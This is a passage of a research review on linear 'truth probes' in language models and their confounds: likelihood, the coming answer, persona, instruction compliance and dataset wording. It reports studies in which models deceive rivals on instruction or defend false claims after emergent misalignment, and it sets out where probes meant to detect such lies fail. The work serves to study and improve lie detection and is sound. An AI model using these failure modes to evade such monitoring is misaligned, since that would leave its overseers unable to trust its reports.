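These results rule out that truth probes detect only how probable a text is. They are less decisive about narrower features, such as the close association between "Beijing" and "China". The web text in the "likely" dataset mostly differs in whether a word fits the grammar or the topic, so a probe trained on it might never pick up an association between a city and its country. Negated statements rule out association as the only feature, since its correlation with truth also reverses when "not" is added. But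 a model could combine association with negation, representing whether the words are associated in an affirmative sentence or unassociated in a negated one. This combination is identical to truth on simple statements about cities, and differs only where the words in a false claim are strongly associated, as in "Bats are blind".

In *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026) reused the "likely" dataset on a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B. They trained one set of mass-mean probes on activations and another on vectors that summarise how part of a layer responds to small changes in its input. The second set transferred better to Marks and Tegmark's true and false statements, and Walker and colleagues conclude that their vectors capture the act of outputting a truthful statement. But the vectors could instead represent text probability more clearly, because probability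 matches truth on the affirmative datasets. The two explanations predict opposite results on negated statements.

Plausibility can also help a probe on tasks that seem to require reasoning. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, a list of premises and asked whether a conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid. The others differed from a valid one by a single edit, usually a change from positive to negative or the reverse. A linear probe tested on forms of argument it had not seen in training had an AUROC of 0.96. When the researchers removed the premises, which made it impossible to judge whether the conclusion followed, a probe still scored 0.82.

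Plausibility contributed more for some edits than for others. Without the premises, the probe scored 0.93 on conclusions altered by negation but only 0.59 on conclusions that kept the same words and swapped their roles. With the premises, it scored 0.92 on the role-swapped conclusions. Villuri and colleagues then designed a task in which plausibility could not help. The model read a series of moves on a grid and judged a claim about the final position. Every false position was the correct one for some other series. With two or three moves, a probe scored 0.70, so the model had computed something about the truth of the claim. With four to six moves, the score fell to 0.58.

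*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) uses truth probes to measure belief, but lists among its limitations that the probes may track coherence or likelihood. The risk is greatest for claims that people of an earlier era believed, which are false but sound plausible. The paper reports that the direction separating these claims from other falsehoods is nearly perpendicular to its truth direction. Ying and colleagues' results showed that such an angle is only weak evidence that two probes read different things. A more direct test is to make false answers more probable without using negation, as von Klinski and colleagues did by placing examples in the prompt.

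### The answer the model is about to give

At the last layer, a linear probe can always read the coming answer, because the model reads it in the same way. To choose between "YES" and "NO", the model multiplies the entries of the final activation h by one fixed set of weights for "YES" and another for "NO". The difference between the two sums is called the margin:

m = (u_YES − u_NO) · h

If only these two answers are allowed, the model answers "YES" when m is above zero. This rule is a linear probe with a threshold of zero. A truth probe trained on the same activations could score well just by approximating these weights if the model gets most of the training questions right.

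Marks and Tegmark reduced this risk by probing plain statements that ask for no answer. Jayabahu probed a model at the point where it answers, in a game that has it tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. In some arms of the experiment, probes trained on ally rounds ranked rival rounds correctly at earlier layers but backwards at later ones. In the main experiment, the model gave the answer the game called for in almost every round, so it is unclear whether the later-layer readings followed that answer or the one the model was about to give.

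Probes are often right when the model's output is wrong, so they can't be reading only the model's coming answer. The model may represent the right answer but not output it. The probe may also make better use of the same uncertain information than the model does, or the activation may contain information that doesn't affect the answer.

### When the probe and the output disagree

Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, sorted these disagreements by how confident each side was. They compared linear probes with the answers of two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, on yes/no questions from web searches (BoolQ), science exam questions (SciQ) and factual claims (CREAK). They defined three types:

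- In confabulation, the model is confident and wrong, while the probe is uncertain.
- In "deception", the model is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right. Liu and colleagues kept the quotation marks because they did not mean to attribute any intention to the model.
- In heterogeneity, the probe does better on some questions and the model on others.

The accuracies for GPT-J were as follows:

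| | BoolQ | SciQ | CREAK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answer | 61.8% | 84.1% | 50.4% |
| Probe | 62.5% | 88.6% | 71.0% |
| Weighted average of the two | 62.7% | 90.5% | 71.3% |

On BoolQ and SciQ, the model was right and the probe wrong almost as often as the reverse, and confident contradictions between them were rare. The gain from averaging the two on SciQ also suggests that each had information the other lacked. Much of the probes' advantage came from better calibration, meaning that answers they gave 70% probability were right about 70% of the time.

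Only CREAK produced many cases of "deception", and the probes also made many errors there. GPT-J's own answers on CREAK were no better than guesses, and Liu and colleagues suspected that a better prompt would have changed the results. Unlike the models, the probes had learned from labelled examples. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT2-XL on labelled questions, its answers beat the probe by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 points on CREAK, although the probe stayed 1.7 points ahead on BoolQ.

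Villuri and colleagues found a simpler cause for one large disagreement. On their reasoning task, Qwen3-0.6B answered "YES" to all 1,200 questions, so its accuracy was 50%, while the probe scored 0.96. The margin, which requires no probe, had an AUROC of 0.89. It tended to be higher for valid conclusions than for invalid ones but was above zero for all of them. For example, if valid conclusions had margins around 4 and invalid ones around 2, the model would say "YES" to both, although a threshold of 3 would separate them. The disagreement therefore doesn't show that the model knew which conclusions were invalid and approved them anyway.

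Fitting one new threshold on other forms of argument raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Adding four worked examples to the prompt had nearly the same effect, mainly because the examples moved the margins back towards zero. The raw model already had the bias, so chat training did not create it.

After this correction, the probe kept some of its advantage over the margin, but less in larger models. Its AUROC exceeded the margin's by 0.076 in the 0.6B model, 0.010 in the 4B model and 0.008 in the 8B model. The probe was still right on about 63% of the 82 questions that the 4B model answered wrongly. Villuri and colleagues therefore recommend comparing a probe with the margin before claiming that a model has hidden knowledge. If both do well while the answers are poor, the threshold is wrong. If only the probe does well, the information has not reached the output. If both do badly, the model may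 have no hidden knowledge to find.

Larger models can also be biased towards "yes". *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* compares pairs drawn from 15 models with up to 405 billion parameters. In just over half of the comparisons, the two models on average accepted more than half of the false claims when answering. After a correction that made the outputs and the probes accept equally many claims, both models in a pair still accepted the same false claim 13.3% of the time when judged by their outputs, and 9.1% when judged by probes. The study attributes this difference to the probes' higher accuracy. A shifted threshold therefore does not explain the whole difference, although these probes, too, were trained on labelled data.

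### Correct answers behind wrong outputs

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) present the best-known evidence for hidden knowledge in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*. They let four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answer questions freely and trained probes to predict whether each answer was correct. The probes predicted correctness best at the words that give the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. For Mistral-7b-instruct on trivia questions, a probe at those words had an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.71 for a probe at the last token and 0.75 for the best score based on output probabilities.

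Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and let the probe choose one. Accuracy hardly changed on questions the model usually got right, but it rose by 30 to 40 points in some other cases, including on questions the model usually got wrong but had answered correctly at least once. They conclude that a model can encode the correct answer and still consistently generate a wrong one, possibly because mechanisms that favour likely text override those that favour truth.

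The probe can choose a correct answer only if the model produced it at least once in the 30 samples. Orgad and colleagues compared the probe with the model's default answer, a random choice and a majority vote, none of which uses the model's own rating of a finished answer. The experiment shows that a probe on the activations can select answers better than these methods, but it doesn't show that the output probabilities couldn't have given the same ranking.

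Transfer between datasets was also limited. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the others, counting a reversed signal as a success. Most scores were above 0.5. But the probes scored little higher than the best method based on output probabilities, except between tasks that require similar skills, such as trivia and questions about film roles. They suggest that earlier evidence of general truth representations may have been overstated.

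That criticism applies to probes for output correctness. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* treats research on those probes as separate from research on statements a model reads. Output probabilities could not explain the transfer to negated translations in Llama-2, because the model assigned higher probability to the false negated statements than to the true ones.

Arithmetic offers a clearer case of information that the model does not use. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) describes probes trained to predict the first digit of a sum. They were more than 90% accurate at predicting the model's answer and about as accurate at predicting the correct one, even when the model got it wrong. The probes succeeded only in the deeper layers. If they had been adding the two numbers in the prompt themselves, they should have succeeded at every layer where those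 numbers were readable. This suggests that the model had done at least part of the calculation, although a probe might still have combined partial results that the model had not put together.

### A frozen probe in a conversation

If a probe reads a stable belief, its reading should stay the same when nothing relevant has changed. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) tested this with one probe across two turns of a conversation. Models first answered short factual questions. Tran trained a logistic regression probe on last-layer activations, averaged over the words of the answer, to predict whether that answer was correct, then froze the probe and applied it to the model's next answer.

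The user sent one of four messages between the model's two answers. One asked the model to answer again and to change its answer only if it was sure it had been wrong. Another agreed with the first answer. The other two rejected it, one supplying the correct answer and the other a plausible wrong one. On 200 trivia questions, Qwen2.5-7B corrected 65 errors when the user supplied the correct answer and none when the user asked it to answer again.

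The probe gives a probability that the answer is correct. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average changes between the two turns were:

| What happened to the answer | Change in the probe's reading |
|---|---|
| Wrong both times, after the user asked again | +0.38 |
| Wrong both times, after the user supplied a wrong answer | +0.27 |
| Wrong, then correct, after the user supplied the correct answer | +0.64 |
| Correct, then wrong, after the user supplied a wrong answer | −0.35 |

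The last two rows are consistent with a probe that reads truth, but the first two are not, because the answers were no more correct than before. Tran concludes that in this model the probe's reading tracks which answer the model keeps, not whether that answer is true. When the user supplied wrong answers, the AUROC of probes tested on questions outside their training data fell from 0.85 to 0.65.

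The probe's reading rose by 0.40 even when the model repeated its wrong answer exactly, so the rise did not depend on a change of wording. The text probability of answers also tended to rise on the second turn, as one would expect of repeated text. But among the wrong answers, the size of that rise was only weakly related to the change in the probe's reading, so text probability does not explain the change well either.

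At first the pattern seemed universal, since readings on persistent errors rose in all 24 combinations of model and dataset. But the probes had trained on the same questions. On Qwen2.5-7B, they separated the first correct and incorrect answers perfectly, so the readings for wrong answers started near zero and could only rise. Tran then repeated the analysis with questions that the probes had not seen. The average changes for answers that stayed wrong were:

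| Model | User asked again | User agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.32 | +0.32 |
| Llama-3-8B | +0.20 | +0.12 |
| Qwen2-7B | +0.07 | +0.02 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | −0.10 | +0.12 |

The rise was too small to distinguish from zero for Qwen2-7B, and the readings fell for Mistral-7B and Phi-4. The result therefore holds clearly for Qwen2.5-7B, with some support from Llama-3-8B. It is also exploratory, because Tran had planned to test two other hypotheses about confidence and neither was supported. Even in Qwen2.5-7B, part of the rise may come from the probe becoming less accurate on second answers. Wrong answers start with low readings, so a loss of accuracy would raise their average.

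A model can believe something false, so a rise on wrong answers is compatible with the probe reading belief. The rise is harder to explain as belief because the user had only asked again or agreed, without offering new evidence. If the probe measures commitment to an answer, its reading would be high for a sincere error and possibly also for a lie that the model keeps repeating, so it might not distinguish the two. Tran did not test models with a reason to lie, did not alter the activations, and makes no claim about what the models believe.

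The study also measured the probability Qwen2.5-7B gave to "true" when asked directly whether its own answer was true. This probability barely changed when the user asked again. But when the model gave up a correct answer for the user's wrong one, the probability fell by 0.85 on average, compared with 0.35 for the probe. In these cases the model stated an answer that it rated as probably false, and the direct question revealed this conflict more clearly than the probe did.

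## Context, personas and instructions

Some of the readings in Tran's experiment changed without any new evidence. Other changes are ones that a probe of beliefs should detect. A person who learns that four children are playing in water should become more confident that they are wet. A changed reading therefore counts against a probe only if the new context is irrelevant to whether the statement is true.

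### A premise before the statement

In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) measured how one sentence changes a probe's reading of the next. Their first dataset describes pictures that the model cannot see. The first sentence, the premise, gives a description such as "Four children are playing in some water" and adds that it is correct. The second, the hypothesis, does the same for "The children are wet". Their other dataset, EntailmentBank, consists of school science questions. Its premises are facts, such as that New York is in the northern hemisphere, and the hypothesis is that a particular answer is correct.

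The premise effect is the difference that the premise makes to the reading of the hypothesis:

PE = p(h; q⁺) − p(h)

Here p(h) is the reading without a premise and p(h; q⁺) is the reading after a premise labelled "correct". Schouten and colleagues then changed the premise in several ways, measured the unwanted change in the reading and divided it by PE.

| Change to the premise | What the reading should do |
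|---|---|
| Random characters replace it | Stay at p(h) |
| An unrelated sentence replaces it | Stay at p(h) |
| The label becomes "incorrect", and the model trusts the text | Stay at p(h) or move the opposite way |
| The label becomes "incorrect", and the model trusts its own knowledge | Stay at p(h; q⁺) |

A reading that satisfies one of the last two expectations must violate the other. Suppose the reading is 0.5 without a premise, 0.9 after a supporting premise labelled "correct" and 0.6 after the same premise labelled "incorrect". PE is 0.4. If the model relies on the text, the reading should not have risen above 0.5, so the error is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. If it relies on what it learned in training, the reading should have stayed at 0.9, so the error is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75.

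The table gives average readings for logistic regression probes on Llama-2-7b, trained on texts that included the premises.

| Dataset | No premise | Supporting, "correct" | Supporting, "incorrect" | Contradicting, "correct" | Contradicting, "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Picture descriptions | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.10 | 0.19 |

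The readings after premises labelled "correct" look like sensible belief revision, but those after premises labelled "incorrect" are odder. The model may well have learned that New York is in the northern hemisphere, which would be good reason to ignore a label calling this incorrect, yet the label brought the reading most of the way back to 0.50. For the pictures, the model has only the label to go on, and a description labelled "incorrect" gives no reason to accept what would follow from it, yet the reading still rose from 0.51 to 0.81. A probe that partly tracked whether the two sentences fit together, regardless of what the text asserts, would produce this rise.

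For many of the probes trained without premises, a string of random characters also changed the reading about as much as the real premise did. Training with premises roughly halved this error on the science questions. Schouten and colleagues found no layer at which a probe beat chance but ignored the premises, so researchers can't avoid the problem by choosing a layer where the model has not yet used the context. They also compared two versions of another model, OLMo-7B. In the later layers, the version trained to follow instructions was more sensitive to the "correct" and "incorrect" labels, which suggests that such training makes a model more likely to treat the text's claims as true.

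*How Context Shapes Truth*, a later paper, measures how context changes the direction itself by comparing activations with and without a supporting document in four chat models of 3 to 12 billion parameters. Documents that contradict what a model learned in training rotate its "truth vector" more than documents that agree with it. But the angle of rotation measures how the document affects the contrast between supporting and refuting a statement, regardless of whether the statement is true. For each statement, the model receives one instruction to support it and another to refute it. The truth vector is the difference between the two activations, with its sign set by whether the statement is true. Swapping the true and false labels would reverse the vectors both with and without the document, leaving the angle between them unchanged.

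### Asking whether a statement is correct

Putting a question such as "Is the following correct?" before a statement adds no evidence about whether the statement is true, but *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* reports that it changes the direction a probe learns. The researchers trained probes for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first on plain statements, then on the same statements placed between that question and the word "Answer:". For simple facts about cities, the two directions were almost perpendicular. Directions learned with differently worded questions were closely aligned with one another.

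Ying and colleagues found that a low cosine can be misleading, but transfer also got worse. When the researchers applied probes trained on plain statements to the versions with a question, performance dropped sharply at certain layers on simple facts and was consistently much lower on statements that required counting cities. The question also improved some transfer between subjects. At layer 25, probes trained on calculations with two operations transferred only weakly to facts about cities when the statements stood alone, but scored 0.96 with a question added.

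One explanation is that the question gives the probe a different feature to read. At the last token, the model is now preparing its answer, and its representation of an upcoming "yes" or "no" can be similar for arithmetic and geography. This would explain why directions learned with different questions resemble one another but not the direction for plain statements. The researchers got consistent results when they replaced the colon after "Answer" with a full stop. This rules out the colon as the cause but not answer preparation, since the model would still be about to answer.

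### Readings that reverse during a conversation

*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* uses probes to classify answers. The researchers told Gemma 3 27B that it was opposite day and showed it two wrong answers. They then gave it a yes/no question, supplied both "Yes" and "No" as replies, and recorded the activation at each. With the opposite-day prompt, the model's accuracy on general factual questions fell from 99% to 12%, and a probe trained without the prompt ranked wrong answers above right ones.

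The researchers suspected that the probe was tracking which answer the model was supposed to give. They therefore retrained it on questions with and without the opposite-day prompt, always labelling the factually correct answer as true. Then they replayed two existing conversations as though Gemma had taken part in them. In one, the model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The retrained probe's readings for general facts stayed roughly the same, but those for questions about the topic of the conversation reversed. The model's own answers changed in the same way:

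| Questions | Accuracy before | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99% | 95% | 95% |
| Consciousness | 86% | 36% | not tested |
| Chakras | 78% | not tested | 0% |

The scoring for consciousness assumes that a language model has no experiences, which some would dispute. The chakras conversation is less open to that objection.

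Several further experiments suggest that the readings followed the role the model was playing. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the readings swung back and forth as the speaker changed, which would be unlikely if argument had persuaded the model. A science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun barely moved the readings, while a story about a conscious language model moved them somewhat more. After the chakras conversation, the researchers added an exchange in which the user asked for a review and the model criticised its earlier replies. The readings for chakras then moved a good part of the way back.

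The reversal also depended on model size. It was clear in the models with 27 and 12 billion parameters, but the 4-billion-parameter model showed little change, perhaps because it followed the conversation less well.

These results count against using the probe to catch a model that has drifted into false claims. The probe reversed on the questions that the model had begun to answer wrongly, so it would have labeled the wrong answers true. The results don't settle whether the probe was tracking what is true according to the current role or which answer fits the conversation, because both explanations predict the same readings in all of these experiments.

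### Falsehoods from an earlier era

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* tests whether playing a character changes a model's probe readings or only its words. A model playing Charles Darwin should accept that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves, which scientists of his time believed. For each of 15 historical personas, the researchers collected 120 such "era-believed" falsehoods and 120 "era-false" statements on similar topics, which the person would have rejected. Both groups are false today, so a probe should score them alike if it tracks truth and differently if it tracks the persona's beliefs.

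The researchers used five methods to change the model:

- a system prompt, which is an instruction placed before the conversation, describing the character and the limits of the character's knowledge;
- up to 32 questions and answers containing biographical facts, without the person's name;
- fine-tuning, meaning further training, on 300 answers written in character;
- Open Character Training, which trains the model to prefer answers that fit a written description of the character and then trains it on the character's reflections about itself;
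- emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task such as giving bad medical advice makes a model broadly harmful. This method involves no historical persona.

With a system prompt, Llama 3.3 70B adopted the character's identity in every test, but its probe scores hardly shifted to match it. For all 15 personas, scores fell less for statements believed in the character's era than for statements considered false at the time. The believed statements still scored close to other falsehoods and did not reach the region of true statements.

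For the methods that retrain the model, the researchers set the average reading to 0 for false statements and 1 for true ones. They also wrote a false claim as if the model had said it, then either challenged it by saying that many experts disagree or asked a further question whose answer depended on the claim.

| Training method | Shift of falsehoods towards "true" | Claims defended | Claims used in later reasoning |
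|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The researchers conclude that ordinary role-play is shallow and that emergent misalignment changes what a model represents as true. The first conclusion has better support because the probe and the behaviour agree. After fine-tuning, the model often retracted a claim people believed in its character's era while staying in character. For emergent misalignment, the 0.28 comes from statements that deny or endorse historical atrocities, the categories where the probe's readings shifted most. Readings for neutral falsehoods barely shifted. Yet the misaligned models defended false claims at high rates in every category, including ordinary facts, so this behaviour did not depend on a shift in the probe's reading.

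For single statements, the probe score only weakly predicted the model's behaviour. After being fine-tuned in character, the model defended about 7% of claims that scored one standard deviation below average and 27% of those that scored one standard deviation above.

Besides the risk that the probe tracks likelihood, the results may be unreliable because the researchers trained the probe on plain text and applied it to chats. Their check of this on Llama gave an AUROC of 0.92 at layer 56 but only chance at layers 24 to 30, and several of their supporting analyses use layer 30. In one of these analyses, they tested whether the biographical facts have to match the persona. The gap between era-believed and era-false statements grew by 0.88 with matching facts, by 0.67 with facts about other historical people, and by about a third of a point with encyclopedia facts. If these figures can be trusted,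 much of the effect on Llama came from historical or factual material in general. On the smaller Qwen 3 8B, only the matching facts had a positive effect.

The readings reversed completely in the chakras conversation, but here a system prompt left them almost unchanged. The two studies used different models, probes and context lengths, so the cause of the difference is unclear. Placing the historical statements in the user's message does not seem to be the cause, because the results hardly changed when the researchers moved the statements to the model's own turn. Even then, the researchers had supplied the statements, and the model might not have made them itself.

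### Anti-factual personas and default belief

Von Klinski and colleagues collected falsehoods that models produce while in character. They wrote system prompts for 15 personas whose views contradict established facts. Five are real-world personas, such as a "staunch flat-earther", five are fictional, such as a citizen of Star Trek's Federation, and five are historical, such as a medieval physician. Each persona received about 100 yes/no questions on which its view is wrong. Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B answered every question twice, once as a helpful assistant and once as the persona. After automatic checks and a review by one of the researchers, 1,486 questions remained, for a total of 8,916 responses.

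Calling the persona's answers lies requires a decision about whose beliefs count. Von Klinski and colleagues use the model's default beliefs, meaning those of its ordinary assistant persona. The model is therefore lying when it says the Earth is flat, even if the system prompt told it to play a flat-earther. An actor who says the same line on stage is not lying in the usual sense, and the researchers accept that these answers are not clear examples of deception. They justify the definition on the grounds that the user receives the same false information whatever the model's reason for giving it.

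Default belief provides a fixed standard while the persona changes. But the researchers dropped every question that the assistant got wrong, so the default belief is always correct on the remaining questions. A probe that read truth or accepted fact would therefore score as well on this dataset as one that read the model's belief.

The first evaluation kept each answer with the system prompt that had produced it, so all the true answers followed "You are a helpful assistant" and all the false ones followed a persona prompt. A probe could score 1 by recognising persona prompts alone. Six of the eight probes from earlier work scored between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama. This count uses the version of one probe that von Klinski and colleagues adapted to chats.

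To remove this cue, the researchers put the same persona system prompt before both answers, so that the two texts differ only in the answer. After "You are a staunch conspiracy theorist", for example, one text continues with a reply that the Moon landing was real and the other with a reply that the government faked it.

Several scores then fell sharply. The Did-You-Lie probe fell the most, from 0.901 to 0.328. This probe adds the question "Did you lie?" after the model's answer and reads the activation at the model's reply. Its score may have fallen because the model replies in character. A flat-earther would think it a lie to call the Earth round, but not to call it flat. When the researchers placed both answers under the helpful-assistant prompt, the same probe scored 0.991. Most of the other earlier probes also did better there than under the persona prompt. One of the two answers was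 still text that the model would not normally produce in that setting, so unfamiliar text alone cannot explain the falls.

### Likelihood, persona belief and compliance

Under the shared persona prompt, the true answer is also less likely than the false one and disobeys the instruction to play the character. Von Klinski and colleagues built three more tests to find out which of these features misled the probes. In each test, the feature being tested always favours the false answer.

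- **Likelihood.** The model plays a game in which wrong answers earn points. After 16 rounds, most of them answered wrongly, the wrong answer to the next question is always the more probable one.
- **Persona belief.** The system prompt introduces a character, Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13. It leaves the model free to agree or disagree with Nora. The true answer is 42.
- **Compliance.** The system prompt demands an answer in square brackets. To the question "What is 7+6?", the true answer is "(13)", which breaks the rule, and the false answer is "[11]", which follows it.

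The persona-belief test checks supervised probes in much the same way that Alice's opinion was used to test CCS. The table shows the AUROC of selected probes on Llama 3.3 70B, listed by training data.

| Training data | Own prompts | Same persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple true and false statements, plain text | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
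| The same statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Facts under honest or dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Characters with a reason to deceive or be honest | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict the system prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
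| New probe, with forced-opposite answers | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The probes did by far the worst on the compliance test. On Llama, every earlier probe scored below chance except one, whose readings were inverted on several other tests. These low scores mean that following the format rule raised a probe's reading more than being correct did. The probes may still have responded to correctness, but the test can't show whether they did because it never varies correctness and compliance separately.

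The failure was less widespread on the other models. The probe trained on answers that repeat or contradict the system prompt scored 0.989 for compliance on Gemma 3, and the Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.990 on Gemma 4. Each probe's confounds evidently depend on both the model and the training data.

In the researchers' example of the likelihood test, the prompt states the correct answer to each question before the model replies, because the answer is needed to score the game. A probe could therefore pass the test by checking whether the reply matches the prompt. Passing shows that a probe does not simply follow likelihood, but it is poor evidence that the probe uses the model's own knowledge.

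### Training data in which truth and compliance coincide

Most training data for truth probes doesn't separate truth from compliance. If a researcher asks a model to state a fact, the true statement is also the one that follows the instruction. In Jayabahu's secret-bit game, the compliant answer is always the true bit in ally rounds and the opposite bit in rival rounds. The scores below are invented to illustrate a probe trained only on ally rounds.

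| Round | Secret bit | Answer called for | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Ally | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |

The two label columns match in the ally rounds, so training a probe to predict the secret bit produces the same probe as training one to predict the called-for answer. In the rival rounds, the bit is 1 twice and 0 twice, which gives four pairs to compare. The round with bit 1 has the higher score in only one pair (0.6 against 0.5), so the AUROC for truth is 0.25. The labels for the called-for answer are reversed in these rounds, so its AUROC is one minus that, or 0.75.

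This arithmetic does not determine whether a probe trained on ally rounds will still track the truth in rival rounds. Jayabahu's main model told rivals the opposite of the truth every time, and its probe reversed almost completely on those rounds. Two other models gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was. Their probes, also trained only on ally rounds, still ranked the rival rounds mostly by truth, with scores of 0.815 and 0.969. Testing the probes on more ally rounds would not have revealed this difference, because every probe would have scored very well.

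Two probes on the same model can pass the same check and then disagree. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B a series of system prompts that told it in different words to deceive rivals. Probes trained afresh for each of 14 prompts scored from 0.080 to 1.000 for truth on the rival rounds. A single probe, trained with another prompt and then left unchanged, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on all 14. For one prompt, the fresh probe scored 0.080 and the unchanged probe 0.986 on the same activations, although both had been perfect on ally rounds. The apparent reversal came from retraining the probe, so it isn't evidence that some wordings made the model hide the truth.

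Jayabahu's remedy, training the probe on both kinds of round, gives a direction that partly overlaps with the old one rather than simply flipping its sign. In four of the models trained by reward, the cosine similarity between the old and new directions at the final layer was between 0.53 and 0.59. However, the mixed probe also had about twice as many training examples, and Jayabahu did not compare probes trained on equal numbers. The remedy also needs labelled examples of deception, which may not be available for a model that has not yet been caught deceiving.

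The prompt states the bit in these rounds, so Jayabahu also tested a version in which the model had to work it out by comparing two quantities under a rule. For an instructed Gemma-2-9B, the mixed probe stayed at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 at deeper layers, whereas a stated bit was readable by layer 4. The delay suggests that the model computed something. But no model Jayabahu tested deceived reliably in this version, so it does not reproduce the case that matters most for lie detection.

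### Forced-opposite training

The new probe of von Klinski and colleagues applies the same remedy to ordinary facts. Two-thirds of its training data consists of simple statements and their negations, in chat format. In the remaining third, the system prompt instructs the model to give the wrong answer. For example, the instruction might be to always answer "No", and the user then asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The researchers supply both replies and label "Yes" as true. The false answer in these examples follows the instruction and has over 99% of the two replies' combined probability. A probe that relied on compliance or likelihood would get all of these examples wrong.

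The perfect scores on the likelihood and compliance tests were therefore to be expected, as the researchers say. The score of 0.976 under a shared persona prompt is more informative, because the training data contained no personas. The probe was trained on claims about capital letters on the periodic table, cities and Spanish words, and then classified claims about astrology, phrenology and the Moon landing.

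Part of the improvement on Llama came from reading the activation at the marker that ends a message instead of at the statement's last token. For the probe trained on plain statements, this raised the score under the persona prompt from 0.607 to 0.898. Using the chat format made little further difference, giving 0.885, and adding the forced-opposite examples raised the score to 0.976. Those examples mattered much more on the other models, where they raised the chat-format probe's score from 0.668 to 0.900 on Gemma 3 and from 0.215 to 0.988 on Gemma 4.

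There is good evidence that other confounds remain. On Gemma 4, the Did-You-Lie probe scored at least 0.990 on all three confound tests but only 0.171 under the shared persona prompt. Something other than the tested features must have caused the low score, as von Klinski and colleagues also conclude. The new probe also has weaknesses. On every model, its worst persona was a fictional one, and for the Harry Potter wizard on Gemma 3 it scored 0.693 under the persona prompt. The researchers suggest that models are trained on so much text about fictional worlds that facts about them are entangled with facts about the real one.

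Style is another possible confound. The two answers share a system prompt, but the assistant wrote one and the persona wrote the other, so they can still differ in style. In the Moon landing example, the true reply appeals to "overwhelming evidence and expert consensus", while the false one begins "It's obvious". A probe that detected the assistant's style could score well without tracking whether the claim is true. Style is less likely to explain the new probe's whole score, because its training statements contain no such cue. A direct test would have each persona state true and false claims in the same style.

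It is also uncertain whether the remedy lasts through a long conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, a probe trained on opposite-day examples, which work much like forced-opposite answers, still reversed after Gemma 3 27B had talked about chakras for long enough. On the same model, the new probe scored 0.843 for a life coach who believes in "quantum manifestation", perhaps the closest of the 15 personas to that conversation. But Von Klinski and colleagues created that persona with a one-line system prompt followed by a single question, and they did not test personas that develop over many turns.

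## Dataset artifacts and baseline checks

In the first persona tests, the system prompts revealed which answers were false. The wording of a dataset can also reveal which statements are false. If most statements ending in "China" are false, a probe can score well by recognising that word. If a city appears in several true training statements and no false ones, a probe can learn to classify statements as true from the city's name alone. Fixed templates make such cues easier to use, because the informative word is always in the same place.

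Activations contain much information about wording. In some of Marks and Tegmark's plots, statements clustered by whether they ended in "China" or contained the word "eighty", rather than by truth. In number comparisons, "eighty" also helps predict the label. If the second number is chosen at random from those below 100, a statement that begins "Eighty-one is larger than" is true about four times in five.

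### What the wording alone can predict

The simplest check is to train a classifier on the text alone, without the language model. Garg did this for Marks and Tegmark's datasets. The classifiers received the words in each statement, the pairs of adjacent words, and all sequences of two to four characters. Garg tried several types of classifier, chose the one that performed best on held-out training data, and called its test accuracy the floor. Chance accuracy is about 0.50 on every dataset.

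| Dataset | Floor | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.46 | 0.40–0.52 |
| Negated cities | 0.45 | 0.39–0.50 |
| Spanish translations | 0.65 | 0.52–0.76 |
| Negated translations | 0.49 | 0.38–0.62 |
| Larger than | 0.99 | 0.97–1.00 |
| Smaller than | 0.97 | 0.96–0.99 |
| Claims about companies | 0.53 | 0.46–0.59 |
| General claims | 0.62 | 0.59–0.65 |

Wording gives little or no help in predicting the labels in most of these datasets, but it almost completely determines the labels of the number comparisons. A weighted sum of words and word pairs can predict most of these labels. For example, if "fifty" has a weight of 5, "eighty" a weight of 8, "than fifty" a weight of −10 and "than eighty" a weight of −16, then "Eighty-one is larger than fifty-four" scores 8 + 5 − 10 = 3, and the reversed statement scores 5 + 8 − 16 = −3. With weights like these for every tens word, the score is the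 first number's tens digit minus the second's, so a positive score means "true". A linear probe could do the same with any activation that records which numbers appear and in what order. High accuracy on held-out comparisons of the same kind is therefore poor evidence that the model represents truth.

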